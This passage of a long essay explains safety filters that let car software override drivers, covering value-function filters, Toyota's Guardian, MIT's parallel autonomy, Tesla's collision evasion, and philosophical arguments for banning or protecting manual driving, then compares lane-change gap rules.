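Suppose the car is drifting at 1 metre per second towards a vehicle 1.5 metres away and can steer back at 3 m/s². It needs 17 centimetres to stop the drift, so if it steers back immediately, the smallest gap, V, is 1.33 metres. After 1.3 seconds of drifting, the gap is 20 centimetres and V is only 3 centimetres. After 1.4 seconds, the gap is still 10 centimetres, but V is about minus 7 centimetres, and steering alone can no longer prevent contact.

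To judge a command, the software needs a second function, Q(x, u), the value that remains if the car carries out command u now and does its best afterwards:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u)) }

At the start of the drift, steering back at once keeps the full 1.33 metres. Drifting for another tenth of a second leaves 1.23 metres, and steering towards the other vehicle at 3 m/s² for that tenth of a second leaves 1.10 metres. The highest Q across all commands always equals V, because V already assumes the best command.

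None of this includes the driver's attention or intentions. The mathematics does not require a human driver, since u can come from any source. Toyota planned to use that property when it promised to fit Guardian to its e-Palette vehicles, built for transport companies, as a second check on whatever driverless software the customer installed.

### Two kinds of filter

The simplest safety filter is what Oh and colleagues call a last-resort filter. While V is above zero, the car does exactly what the driver commands. When V reaches zero, the software ignores the driver and carries out the command with the highest Q.

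Of the filters that still prevent the crash, this one leaves the driver the most freedom, but its corrections are sudden and, because it ignores what the driver is doing, can be much larger than necessary. Control can also switch rapidly back and forth if the driver steers out of the safe set as soon as the software has brought the car back and returned control. Jiang and Astolfi, in *Shared-Control for Typical Driving Scenarios*, deal with this by adding a buffer between the safe and dangerous states. A car that enters the buffer from the safe side stays under the driver's control, and one that enters from the dangerous side stays under the software's. The software's share of control, λ, is therefore always 0 or 1 and changes only once the car has crossed the whole buffer.

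Oh and colleagues prefer a filter that starts from the driver's command and alters it as little as possible. At every time step it picks the command u that comes nearest to the driver's and satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x)

The number γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much of its remaining safety the car may use up in one step. With γ = 0.9, a command must leave at least nine tenths of the present safety value, while with γ = 0 it only has to keep the car inside the safe set.

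While V is zero or more, the filter always has at least one command it can accept, because the best command has a Q equal to V, which is never less than γV. Any command it accepts leaves a value of zero or more, so the car is still in the safe set at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

The reasoning fails outside the safe set. If V is −1 and γ is 0.9, a command needs a Q of at least −0.9 to qualify, but the highest available is −1. The designer must then decide separately what the car should do. Inagaki's driver, who has a braking tanker ahead and a car approaching in the next lane, could be in this position. The last-resort filter would pick the command with the highest Q, but Q measures distance and does not reflect who would be hurt.

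### Early corrections and late ones

In an invented state, V = 1 and a command u has the value Q = 1 − 1.5u, where u ranges from 0 (holding the lane) to 1 (steering fully towards an occupied lane). If the driver asks for u = 0.4, Q would be 0.4.

With γ = 0.9, the filter requires 1 − 1.5u to be at least 0.9, so u can be at most 0.1/1.5, or 0.067. The car turns one sixth as much as the driver asked. With γ = 0, the filter requires 1 − 1.5u to be at least 0, so u can be as high as 0.667 and the driver gets the full 0.4.

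If the same rule holds in every state, so that Q = V − 1.5u, the filter allows steering of at most (1 − γ)V/1.5. It first interferes with a driver who keeps asking for 0.4 when this limit falls below 0.4.

| γ | Most steering allowed at V = 1 | A command of 0.4 is cut once V is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.6 |

Suppose the driver starts at V = 6 and holds the wheel at 0.4. With γ = 0, the car follows the driver's steering for ten steps, and V falls by 0.6 at each one. V reaches 0 at the tenth step, and the steering the car allows then drops from 0.4 to 0 in a single step. With γ = 0.9, the car first limits the steering at the second step, to 0.36, and lowers the limit by 10% at each step after that. After ten steps, it still allows steering of 0.14, and V is about 2.1.

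The gradual filter gives the driver a chance to notice a problem while there is still room to correct it, but it also limits the driver's freedom. At V = 1, a command of 0.4 was safe because it would have left the car with a positive value, but the filter with γ = 0.9 reduced it anyway. That is a false block by the definition used here, and it results from the setting of γ even when the sensors are perfect. On the racing simulator, the gradual filter intervened more often but more gently than the last-resort filter.

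Another weakness of the last-resort filter is that it checks the present state but ignores the size of the command. If V starts at 1, a driver who holds 0.4 brings it to 0.4 in one step. That is still above zero, so the filter allows the next command, and V falls to −0.2. A real system would need very frequent checks or a safety margin. The nearest-command filter with γ = 0 checks the command itself, so it would cut the second command to 0.267 and V would stop at exactly zero.

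The effect of γ depends on the length of the time step. The racing software ran 30 times a second. At that rate, γ = 0.9 allows V to fall to about 4% of its starting value within one second. At 10 times a second, the same γ would let it fall only to 35%. A rule on how early a car may interfere would have to set both γ and the time step.

### Where the values come from

Nobody can write down V for a car in traffic. Exact methods calculate it at every point on a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, but their racing car produced 133 numbers at each step.

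They estimated Q with a neural network instead. The software drove a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit for 12.8 million time steps, which took more than three weeks on one computer. Accurate values matter most near the edge of the safe set, and a car that starts from rest seldom gets there, so a separate driving program repeatedly brought the car up to speed and steered it into dangerous situations.

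The proof that the car never leaves the safe set assumes correct Q values, but a neural network only approximates them, which weakens the guarantee. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the low failure rate they measured.

The safe set also depends on assumptions about other drivers. If the software had to allow for the opponent swerving into the car at any moment, driving side by side would never count as safe and overtaking would be impossible. Oh and colleagues therefore trained the network with opponents that behaved roughly as racing drivers do, and accepted that they could not rule out every collision. The same problem arises on motorways, where a car in the next lane can always veer. A guardian system has to assume that it probably won't, and which lane changes count as safe depends on how unlikely the system assumes a swerve to be.

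Their simulated track was dry and windless, and the other cars were all the same model. Oh and colleagues describe such design limits as a kind of social contract that sets out, for the operator, the public and policymakers, the conditions under which the machine must be safe. If a system can refuse a driver, the contract should also specify what the system does outside those conditions. The cautious choice would be to make every intervention there soft.

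### A limit on the chance of a collision

Researchers at MIT had already tried to handle uncertainty about other road users directly. In 2017, with funding from the Toyota Research Institute, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues published *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, which describes a design meant to keep the car's commands as close as possible to the driver's while keeping the probability of a collision below a set limit.

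The software has no V. Ten times a second, it plans a path for about the next nine seconds and looks for the one that minimises a cost:

cost = β·w(t)·J_h + (1 − w(t))·J_t, added up over the whole plan

J_h grows as the planned steering and acceleration move further from the driver's current command. J_t is lower for a smooth path that makes progress and stays near the middle of the lane. The weight w(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after half a second. The factor β is large, so the driver's command dominates the immediate future and the software's own plan takes over further ahead. The researchers chose this because the software can measure what the driver is doing now but cannot predict what the driver will want in three seconds. The car carries out only the first command of the plan and then plans again.

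The planned path must keep the car on the road, avoid cornering too fast, and stay outside an ellipse around every other vehicle. Each ellipse covers the area where that vehicle is likely enough to be, and it grows for later moments in the plan because the prediction becomes less certain. In effect, a plan that avoids all the ellipses for nine seconds substitutes for membership in the safe set.

The growing ellipses change which manoeuvres the car blocks. In one simulation, the software let the driver merge in front of another vehicle when it ignored uncertainty, but blocked the same merge when it accounted for the uncertainty. Lowering the maximum allowed collision probability enlarges the ellipses and rules out more gaps, including some that would have been safe. Schwarting and colleagues also capped how far the ellipses could spread sideways, because vehicles usually stay in their lanes.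 The cap keeps the car from blocking every attempt to pass, but it also makes the check least reliable when a neighbouring vehicle changes lanes without warning.

They tested the design with a real steering wheel and pedals connected to a simulation. The driver gave deliberately unsafe inputs in 50 randomly generated left turns across traffic, and the car had no collisions. When an aggressive driver accelerated into the junction, the software stopped the car, waited for a gap and then let the driver join the traffic. With a calm driver, the software's commands barely differed from the driver's, and it did not pull away when the driver waited at the junction longer than safety required.

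Fifty trials without a crash are encouraging but cannot exclude a true crash rate of up to about 6%, which would be far too high for real roads. The simulation also gave the software the exact position of every other vehicle and a prediction of where each would go. The test therefore shows that the planning works when the perception is right. A real guardian system would make most of its mistakes before planning starts, when it detects other vehicles and predicts their movements.

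### What became of Guardian

Pratt said in 2019 that Toyota would build Guardian and offer it to other carmakers, under the slogan "Guardian for all". The research continued, and MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes an online talk in which John Leonard, a roboticist who worked with the institute, showed the system detecting an unaware driver, taking control and later offering to return it. Pratt also wrote the opening message of Toyota's white paper on its automated driving programmes (Toyota, 2022).

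Toyota seems never to have announced a production car with Guardian, or to have said publicly that it had dropped the plan. In April 2025, Waymo, which had developed driverless cars instead, announced that it and Toyota would explore a new platform for driverless vehicles and look at how Waymo's technology could improve the cars people own (Waymo, 2025). The second part could lead to a system like Guardian built from the software of an operating robotaxi, which is almost exactly the transfer Pratt had described, but the announcement didn't commit either company to building one.

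### Self-driving software that intervenes in manual driving

Tesla was the first to put the broadest form of this idea on public roads. On 4 September 2026, it announced that its self-driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), could activate itself while a person was driving. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* notes that several other carmakers have worked on evasive steering for years. Tesla's version differs in using the same software that drives the car at other times.

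The feature, Automatic Collision Evasion, has two triggers, one of which is an imminent frontal collision that braking alone may not prevent. The car can then steer, brake or accelerate to avoid the obstacle. According to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026), this works only on highways at speeds below 85 mph (137 km/h), when the road is not slippery and the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists.

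The other trigger is the driver's behaviour, such as reaching towards the back seat or possibly switching off the self-driving software by accident, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek* reports that this trigger works at about 36 to 137 km/h, and not only on motorways. In late September an owner posted a video of a car that took over just before hitting a kerb, and Teslarati thinks this trigger was the cause.

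During a manoeuvre, a Tesla's accelerator does nothing, and light braking slows the car without ending the manoeuvre. The driver gets control back by turning the wheel firmly. By contrast, the driver can stop ordinary emergency braking by steering sharply, accelerating hard, or pressing and releasing the brake, according to *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a page of the Model S manual.

Drivers can thus override Tesla's new Automatic Collision Evasion with the steering wheel but no longer with the accelerator, an override the company had defended to the French investigators after the Paris crash. This division seems reasonable, since people press the wrong pedal by mistake more often than they turn the wheel firmly the wrong way. It is less convincing when a sudden swerve startles the driver, who could grip the wheel, pull against the car and cancel a correct manoeuvre without meaning to.

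The manual also describes a smaller intervention, Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, for cars that are stationary or moving at under 10 mph. If a driver presses hard on the accelerator in front of a closed garage door, the car reduces the motor's power, so it still hits the door but more slowly. This partial response to the driver's command is close to the remedy proposed above for the Paris crash, though it works only at parking speeds.

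Electrek objects that Automatic Collision Evasion could intervene when there is no danger. Needless braking is unpleasant, but needless steering can cause the crash the system was meant to prevent, and Electrek had reported the same generation of software swerving towards a ditch. Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* reports that American regulators closed their investigation of Tesla's false braking in July 2026, after complaints had fallen from hundreds to a handful. That is some evidence against Electrek's objection, but little evidence about steering, since the complaints were about braking.

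Electrek also wanted a way to switch the feature off. According to Teslarati, it works only when both the self-driving software and automatic emergency braking are enabled, so disabling either should turn it off. A driver who wants emergency braking without emergency steering would have to turn off the self-driving software.

The inattention trigger is furthest from the guardian idea because the software takes over the driving. It steers the car to safety and then, according to the release notes, will "continue driving" until it hands control back. The driver remains responsible throughout, so a person the car has just classified as too distracted to drive must supervise a system they did not switch on. Mütze's complaint about lane changes that the car initiates applies more strongly here. The objection would mostly disappear if Tesla accepted responsibility from the moment the software engaged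 until the driver took over again.

Tesla's conditions also show how far production cars are from the theory's safe set. The software intervenes only in a few recognised emergencies, rather than testing every driver command against a value function. It also works only in cars with recent hardware whose owners have bought or subscribed to the self-driving software, so it falls short of Guardian for all. An attentive driver who starts a lane change without noticing the car in the blind spot sets off neither trigger. For that mistake, drivers still depend on the older lane-change blocks, which they can overpower with one hand.

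## The cases for banning manual driving and for protecting it

Lane-change blocks and guardian systems are designed for cars that people still drive. Some philosophers argue that nobody should drive on public roads once driverless cars are safe enough. Such a ban would end the question of whether the driver or the car can overrule the other, because there would be no driver. A small movement instead wants the law to guarantee that people can keep driving themselves.

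### The comparison with drunk driving

The best-known moral argument for banning manual driving concerns third parties, meaning everyone a car endangers apart from its driver. Sparrow and Howard, two philosophers at Monash University in Australia, make it in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017).

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to put others at risk without consent.
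2. The public accepts the risk of car travel as the price of transport and convenience. It resents risk beyond that price, as the support for laws against drunk driving shows.
3. Once driverless cars put third parties at less risk than human drivers do, people can have transport and convenience at the lower risk.
4. Anyone who then takes the wheel exposes others to a risk that transport and convenience do not require.
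5. Doing so is wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is wrong, and the law should forbid it.

The claim about public resentment is the weakest, because people accept many risks that transport does not strictly require. Sparrow and Howard concede that a lower speed limit would be safer, and that concern about road deaths has not produced public support for compulsory speed limiters. They answer that drivers see a limiter as a loss, whereas a driverless car relieves them of a chore, so the public will have little sympathy for anyone who refuses a driverless car. This may predict public opinion correctly, but it does not provide a moral reason for a ban. People who love driving would also lose more from a car without a steering wheel than from a speed limiter.

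In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey object that Sparrow and Howard barely argue for the comparison with drunk driving, and they offer their own argument. They hold that if two ways of reaching a goal are equally available and about equally effective and costly, but one puts others at a significantly higher risk of death or injury, people must avoid the riskier one. By this principle, driving becomes wrong once driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about as much, serve people's purposes as reliably, and put others at less risk.

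Drunk driving is their main evidence for the principle. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong, even though avoiding it may mean finding a sober driver or waiting for hours. Riding in a driverless car would usually be less trouble than either. They consider losing the pleasure of driving a modest sacrifice, and think that pleasure no more justifies endangering others than the pleasure of drinking does.

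The duty depends on each person's costs. Someone whose old car still runs may keep driving it if a driverless car would cost much more, but someone hiring a car for a road trip must choose a driverless one if the price is the same. Bhargava and Berkey are writing about Level 5 cars, and Waymo's are Level 4, so by their own account the duty does not yet apply.

*Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (Müller and Gogoll, 2020) defends banning manual driving from regular traffic once driverless cars are significantly safer. It uses a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risk of ordinary traffic is too large to ignore and that people do not accept such risks without compensation. Today the compensation is plausibly that they can travel by car too. People riding in driverless cars would travel just as well while endangering others less, and could reasonably ask what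 manual drivers offer in return for the risk they impose.

Müller and Gogoll end with a proposal to accommodate people who are fond of driving, since their ban applies only to regular traffic. Bhargava and Berkey would also let people drive on racetracks and private roads, with a driverless vehicle towing the car there on a trailer. That might suit people who enjoy cornering hard, but it offers little to those who enjoy crossing the country by car or driving to work.

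Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, suggests that manual driving may become wrong only when something better arrives, as surgery without anaesthetic did after the 1840s. Turner's principle is that continuing a harmful practice is wrong when a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and does the same job. It is debatable whether a driverless car does the same job, because the rider gains time to work or sleep but loses manual control. Turner therefore accepts a looser match when the alternative prevents more harm.

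Turner also notes that a person can think a practice wrong without wanting to outlaw it, but believes a government can justify a mandate if people fail to switch voluntarily. The distinction allows for the view that people ought to stop driving but the state ought not to make them. The other arguments address this view only briefly.

### The average driver and the careful one

All these arguments depend on driverless cars being safer than human drivers. But a small share of drivers causes most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers.

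Suppose that 100 drivers cause 100 deaths over some long period, and that 10 of them cause half. Each of those 10 causes 5 deaths on average, and each of the other 90 causes about 0.56. A driverless car that caused 0.8 would be safer than the average driver, who causes 1, but more dangerous than 90 of the 100 drivers. If everyone had to use driverless cars, deaths would fall from 100 to 80. If only the 10 most dangerous drivers had to, deaths would fall to 58.

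Sparrow and Howard treat the choice of standard as an ethical dispute. Consequentialists, who judge policies by their results, would bring in driverless cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. Someone who thinks the state must not sacrifice some people's safety for others' might wait until the cars are safer than most drivers, or even the best. In the invented example, though, removing only the dangerous drivers gives the best results, provided the state can identify them. Virginia's speed limiter law uses convictions to identify some of them, but many dangerous drivers have a clean record until their first bad crash.

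The objection may not last. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to close the gap between the average driver and the best quickly, because they regard it as a difference of degree. If a driverless car causes fewer deaths than even a careful driver would, banning everyone from driving would save more lives than banning only a few people.

### How a ban could come about

Sparrow and Howard imagine two kinds of lawsuit that could lead to a ban. In one, a person takes the wheel of a car with a state-of-the-art self-driving system and injures someone, who sues on the ground that driving at all was negligent. In the other, an injured person or the government sues a manufacturer for selling cars that people can drive, since the casualties were foreseeable. Lower costs could have much the same effect without a law, because driverless cars would be cheaper to insure and a car without manual controls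 is cheaper to build than one that can be driven either way.

Cars last too long for governments to ban manual driving overnight. The average car was 9.8 years old in the EU and 11.4 in the United States when Sparrow and Howard wrote, so they expect governments to require that new cars drive themselves and have no manual option. Governments might instead forbid people to drive a car by hand on public roads if it can drive itself. People who wanted to keep driving would then avoid cars with self-driving software, and so would also go without any guardian system that runs on that software, as Tesla's collision evasion does.

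Bhargava and Berkey would ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars for use on public roads but allow used sales at first, since many people could not afford anything else. They suggest tax credits for buyers of driverless cars, extra taxes on ordinary cars and government buybacks while driverless cars still cost more.

A car without manual controls has no driver override. Müller and Gogoll call it debatable whether people should always have an emergency mode that gives them control, but they don't pursue the question. If a ban on manual driving allowed such a mode, designers would again have to decide when an override counts, this time for passengers with little driving practice.

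The futurist Peter Diamandis has predicted in a newsletter that driverless cars will become so safe that manual driving will look as reckless as drunk driving did in the 1980s, and that a ban on it will follow. The AI Philosopher quotes this prediction in *The Day You're Not Allowed to Drive* to attack it. Defant (2026) argues more modestly in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* that people should compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with perfection. In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads.

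Legislators in at least two American states have been considering limits on driverless cars instead. Revere Journal's *Our Legislature Should not Stand in the Way of Waymo* (2026) opposes two Massachusetts bills that it says would in effect ban driverless cars. Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) attacks a New York proposal to require a human driver in cars for hire. Both argue that the restrictions would lead to more deaths, and Revere Journal adds that ride-hailing drivers fear for their jobs. Such measures protect driving as paid work but do not secure a private motorist's right to drive manually.

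Public opinion would probably make a ban on manual driving hard to pass. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* cites a survey by City, University of London, in which 61% of respondents wanted driverless cars to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision. Only 18% were comfortable with cars as safe as the average driver. The survey is several years old and concerned allowing driverless cars on the road. People would presumably want the cars to be even safer before giving up manual driving.

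### The freedom to drive

Alex Roy, a rally driver and writer, started the Human Driving Association in early 2018 after reading a manifesto on shared transport by Robin Chase, former head of the car-sharing company Zipcar, according to UnHerd (2019). Planetizen, a news site on urban planning, reports that the association wants every car to have a steering wheel and be fully drivable by a person. The association's manifesto also proposes a constitutional right to drive, limited by safety technology, according to Viodi's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

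The subtitle of The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto* calls driving a privilege, not a right. This is consistent with the proposed amendment, which would create a right to drive that Americans do not yet have. The manifesto's main complaint is that advocates of driverless cars present human driving and safety as opposites, when people could have both.

CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020) suggests that a right to drive manually may already exist in Germany. Its writer opposes a ban but expects some places to adopt one if human driving proves far less safe than automated driving.

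The freedom at stake is partly freedom of movement. The car let people, especially women, go where they liked without consulting a train timetable (Engineering Ethics Blog, 2019). The blog's writer questions the initial impression that driverless cars would preserve this freedom because they go wherever the passenger chooses. For people who cannot drive because of a medical condition, driverless cars add freedom.

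Defenders of driving worry about who would control automated cars. The AI Philosopher compares the promise of safer roads with the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and warns that people who accept control for their own protection do not get their freedom back. The comparison is loose, but the future described by Sparrow and Howard, who favour a ban, gives it some support. Companies would sell contracts for transport, and passengers would enter their destinations in an app. Central services would allocate routes, and cars would bid in an electronic auction for the right to cross a junction. Whoever ran such a system could know where everyone went and could delay or refuse a journey.

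This is a good reason for strict limits on data and for letting people own driverless cars that work without a central service. It is a weaker reason for a right to steer, because a manually driven car with a data connection can also report its position. Still, people could keep steering for themselves if the limits on data failed, and a government would find it harder to stop people from travelling if they could drive.

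### Consent and the burden of proof

Not everyone who uses the roads has agreed to share them with human drivers. A child on the pavement has not, and an adult who accepts a risk that nobody can avoid has not thereby accepted one that a neighbour could easily avoid.

Consent matters more for the people inside the cars, because a ban would make careful drivers trust their lives to software whether they wanted to or not. Bhargava and Berkey answer by comparing the ban with compulsory vaccination, which they support. They argue that a vaccine intrudes on the body and brings a small risk of a new kind, whereas a driverless car only reduces a risk that drivers already run. But driverless cars also bring a new risk, that many cars will make the same mistake at once. Cars running the same software effectively have the same driver, as Sparrow and Howard observe, so a single fault could affect thousands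 of them on the same day.

North Dakota University System puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that there is a duty to use driverless cars. It is fairly easy to show that riding in one is permissible, but showing that doing anything else is wrong takes much stronger evidence, because a duty removes a choice. Under the article's conditions, such a duty exists only if the technology significantly lowers the risk of severe harm to people who have not chosen that risk. The technology must also spread the risks fairly and not burden the user excessively, and there must be no considerably better alternative.

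The article concluded that driverless cars were far from reliable enough, but the insurance record cited by Reason has since made that judgement out of date. The article's conditions are still reasonable. It finds the case for a duty strongest for drivers who pose an unusually high risk, such as drunk drivers and people with certain medical conditions. That agrees with the invented example in which banning ten dangerous drivers saved more lives than banning all hundred.

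The strictest argument from liberty starts from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Many liberals take harm to mean a violation of someone's rights. People plausibly have a right not to face significant risks that serve no purpose, but they cannot have a right against every small risk, because that would rule out even jogging on a pavement.

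A defender of manual driving can argue that if going for a drive for fun violates nobody's rights, neither does driving to work when a driverless car is available. Going for a drive instead of staying at home exposes others to the whole risk of the drive. Driving to work instead of riding there in a driverless car adds only the difference between the risks of manual and driverless travel, which is smaller for a trip of the same length.

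American roads saw 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to Defant. At that rate, a 20-mile drive has about a 1 in 4 million chance of ending in a death, possibly the driver's. If drinking makes the trip ten times as dangerous, the chance is still only about 1 in 420,000, yet hardly anyone wants drunk driving to be legal. So the small risk of a single trip does not settle whether the state may forbid it. Small risks also add up. Over a long life of driving, about 600,000 miles, the chance reaches about 1 in 140.

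Bhargava and Berkey accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong, even today, so they do not share the liberal argument's premise about driving for fun. Most people would probably find their view too strict, but the liberal argument needs more support than a shared feeling that a Sunday drive is harmless, because people once felt much the same about driving home after a few drinks.

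### Driving as a skill

Other defenders, including the philosopher Matthew Crawford, value driving as a skill. Sparrow and Howard grant much of this. They describe how a car becomes an extension of its driver, who uses it to exercise agency and express a personality, and they expect this bond to break once cars become transport pods. North Dakota University System fears more broadly that people who let machines decide for them become less able to decide for themselves.

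Bhargava and Berkey would count the loss of manual driving as a modest loss of pleasure. That understates it, because people can lose an ability they value without being any less content. But valuing a skill does not entitle anyone to practise it at other people's risk. Archers, for example, practise on ranges so that they don't endanger others.

A better reply is that much of a driver's skill lies in dealing with other people, which a racetrack cannot teach. In the City survey, 91% of respondents said consideration for other road users matters as much as the formal rules, and 77% thought the Highway Code is not always enough and that good driving can call for common sense. Judging when to let in a hesitant driver, for example, is a skill that exists only in traffic. A ban would therefore cause a real loss, though it is hard to weigh against deaths.

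### Whether the case for a ban survives guardian systems

The arguments for a ban mostly compare driverless cars with unassisted drivers. Bhargava and Berkey compare them with "standard vehicles", their term for non-autonomous ones. The driver assistance that Sparrow and Howard discuss is automation that a person supervises. They reject it because supervisors stop paying attention and may need more than 30 seconds to understand the situation again. Pratt pointed out that a guardian system reverses these roles, with the automation supervising the person, so the objection does not apply to it.

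The safety gained by banning manual driving depends on how much risk a guardian system already removes. Suppose unassisted drivers impose 100 units of risk on others and driverless cars impose 20.

| Share of risk the guardian system removes | Risk to others with a guardian system | Extra risk compared with a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 units, or 400% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 units, or 150% |
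| 75% | 25 | 5 units, or 25% |
| 78% | 22 | 2 units, or 10% |

Bhargava and Berkey suggest that even a 5 or 10% greater risk to a large population is significant. By that standard, drivers would have a duty to switch to driverless cars unless their guardian system was almost as safe. Turner sets a stricter test, under which a practice is wrong only if it does significant harm and the alternative is significantly less harmful. If a guardian system removed 75% of the risk, a ban would gain 5 units instead of the 80 it would gain without the system, and Turner's condition might no longer hold.

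The percentage by which a human driver is riskier than a driverless car is a poor guide to whether to ban manual driving. If driverless cars became ten times safer, with their risk falling from 20 units to 2, a driver at 25 units would be more than 12 times as risky as a driverless car, but no more dangerous to people outside the car than before. The number of deaths a ban would still prevent seems a better test, and a good guardian system would greatly reduce that number.

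A guardian system would also count as an alternative under the burden-of-proof conditions in North Dakota University System's article. If requiring guardian systems in new cars would provide most of the safety benefit of a ban, supporters of a ban have to justify it by the deaths that guardian systems would not prevent.

Cars that override their drivers to prevent crashes would not remove every reason to ban manual driving. Sparrow and Howard predict that human drivers will learn to cut in front of driverless cars because those cars always give way. A system that intervenes only to prevent a crash would not stop them, since the driverless car would brake and avoid the crash.

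The other is that safety may improve faster as the last human drivers leave the road. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Each extra percentage point would save about 210 lives a year between 10% and 50%, and about 300 between 50% and 90%. The gain grows partly because driverless cars can transmit their planned moves to one another. A manually driven car could transmit its position and speed, but not what its driver will decide next. These are forecasts, and guardian systems would presumably save some of the same lives.

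When drivers can override a guardian system, they can cancel correct interventions and bring back some of the risk the system removes. Anyone who wants to keep manual driving legal by making it nearly as safe as driverless driving therefore has a reason to accept interventions that drivers cannot override when the danger is clearest.

### Which restrictions the liberty argument rules out

Roy, the founder of the Human Driving Association, favours what he calls augmented driving and has accepted something close to a hard intervention. Slashdot's *Sentimental Humans Launch A Movement to Save (Human) Driving* quotes a newspaper report in which he describes a system that would stop a person driving into a wall by turning the wheel back. Unless the driver can switch the system off beforehand, it is hard to reconcile with the association's demand that every car be fully drivable under human control.

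Mill's principle supports a lane-change block more than it supports Roy's example. A driver alone in a car who steers into a wall may harm nobody else, so stopping that driver is paternalism, which Mill opposed, whereas a driver who steers into an occupied lane endangers the people in it. A block that acts only when such a crash is otherwise unavoidable leaves the driver free to choose the destination, the route and almost every movement of the car. It can also work from the car's own sensors, without sharing the car's location.

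The liberty argument also matters for how designers build the block. A false block takes away a freedom that endangers nobody, and in the case of Inagaki's tanker it may endanger the driver. For the same reason, someone who puts liberty first would prefer a filter that intervenes late to one that corrects early. Software updates could later make the system refuse actions unrelated to crashes, and the worry about central control would then apply to manually driven cars as well. A person who cares about liberty can therefore accept a block and still demand that the law fix its purpose and limit its errors.

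Some ethicists go further and argue that human drivers should accept new restrictions if they share the road with driverless cars. Driverless cars keep to the rules, while people speed, follow too closely and drive after drinking, and each is hard for the other to predict. These ethicists would rather make human driving more like automated driving than program driverless cars to bend the rules as people do. They favour speed limiters and alcohol locks, which stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. In their view, once a safer way of travelling exists, people who decline it should take extra precautions.

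The ethicists expect two objections. The first is that a speed limiter takes away a freedom. They reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to drive dangerously, so the driver loses only the physical ability to do so. The second is that people have more dignity when they obey a law by choice than when a machine makes them obey. The ethicists reply that safety matters more than this kind of dignity in traffic, and that drivers would still have many other rules to follow by choice.

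This is the most persuasive of the compromises, because it asks little of careful drivers and lets everyone keep driving. It is also close to what some enthusiasts already accept. The Drive's *We Need An NRA-Type Lobby for Human Driving* proposes a ban on all phones except hands-free ones built into the car, a one-year driving ban for a first drink-driving offence, a lifetime ban for a second, and voluntary alcohol locks. The remaining disagreement is over whether the locks should be compulsory, since they would miss most of the people they are meant for if only responsible drivers chose to install them.

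A driver who accepts a compulsory speed limiter has little reason to reject a lane-change block on principle, since the limiter can act for a whole journey and the block lasts only a second or two. The driver can still object that the block will sometimes be wrong, because it depends on an estimate of whether a gap is safe, while a limiter needs only the speed limit.

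## Can a car tell an unsafe lane change from a safe one?

A lane-change block needs a rule for when a gap is too small, and the published rules differ widely. If a car at 80 km/h starts to move in front of one doing 100 km/h, one rule triggers the block only when the faster car is within about 11 metres, while another triggers it within about 93 metres.

### Two rules for the same gap

*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) describes driving simulator trials at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The system acted if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 0.033 radians, about 2 degrees, towards a vehicle in the next lane, and that vehicle was within 5 metres or had a time to collision of 2 seconds or less. The system calculated time to collision by dividing the gap by the difference in speed. A car at 100 km/h closes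 on one at 80 km/h at 5.6 metres per second, so 2 seconds corresponds to a gap of 11 metres.

If the two cars travel at the same speed, the gap never closes and the time to collision is infinite, so the rule also needs the 5-metre condition, which takes over whenever the closing speed is below 2.5 metres per second. According to crash data that Alzamili cites, lane-change crashes are most common when the other vehicle is between 1 metre ahead of the car's front bumper and 9 metres behind its rear bumper. A vehicle 7 metres behind at the same speed is in that zone but too far away to trigger the system.

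A gap of 11 metres is enough if nothing else goes wrong. If the driver behind reacts after 1 second, 5.6 metres remain, and braking at 2.8 m/s² avoids a collision. But if the car that moved in makes an emergency stop, the car behind will hit it.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, starts from that emergency stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it for driverless cars on behalf of Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance systems. They define the safe distance between two cars as the smallest gap that still prevents a collision if the car in front brakes hard and the car behind is slow to respond:

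d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time of the driver behind. During that time the car behind may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h is behind one travelling at 80 km/h. The car behind takes 1 second to respond, holds its speed during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 27.8 metres before braking and another 96.5 metres while stopping. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 30.9 metres, so the gap must be at least 27.8 + 96.5 − 30.9, or about 93 metres.

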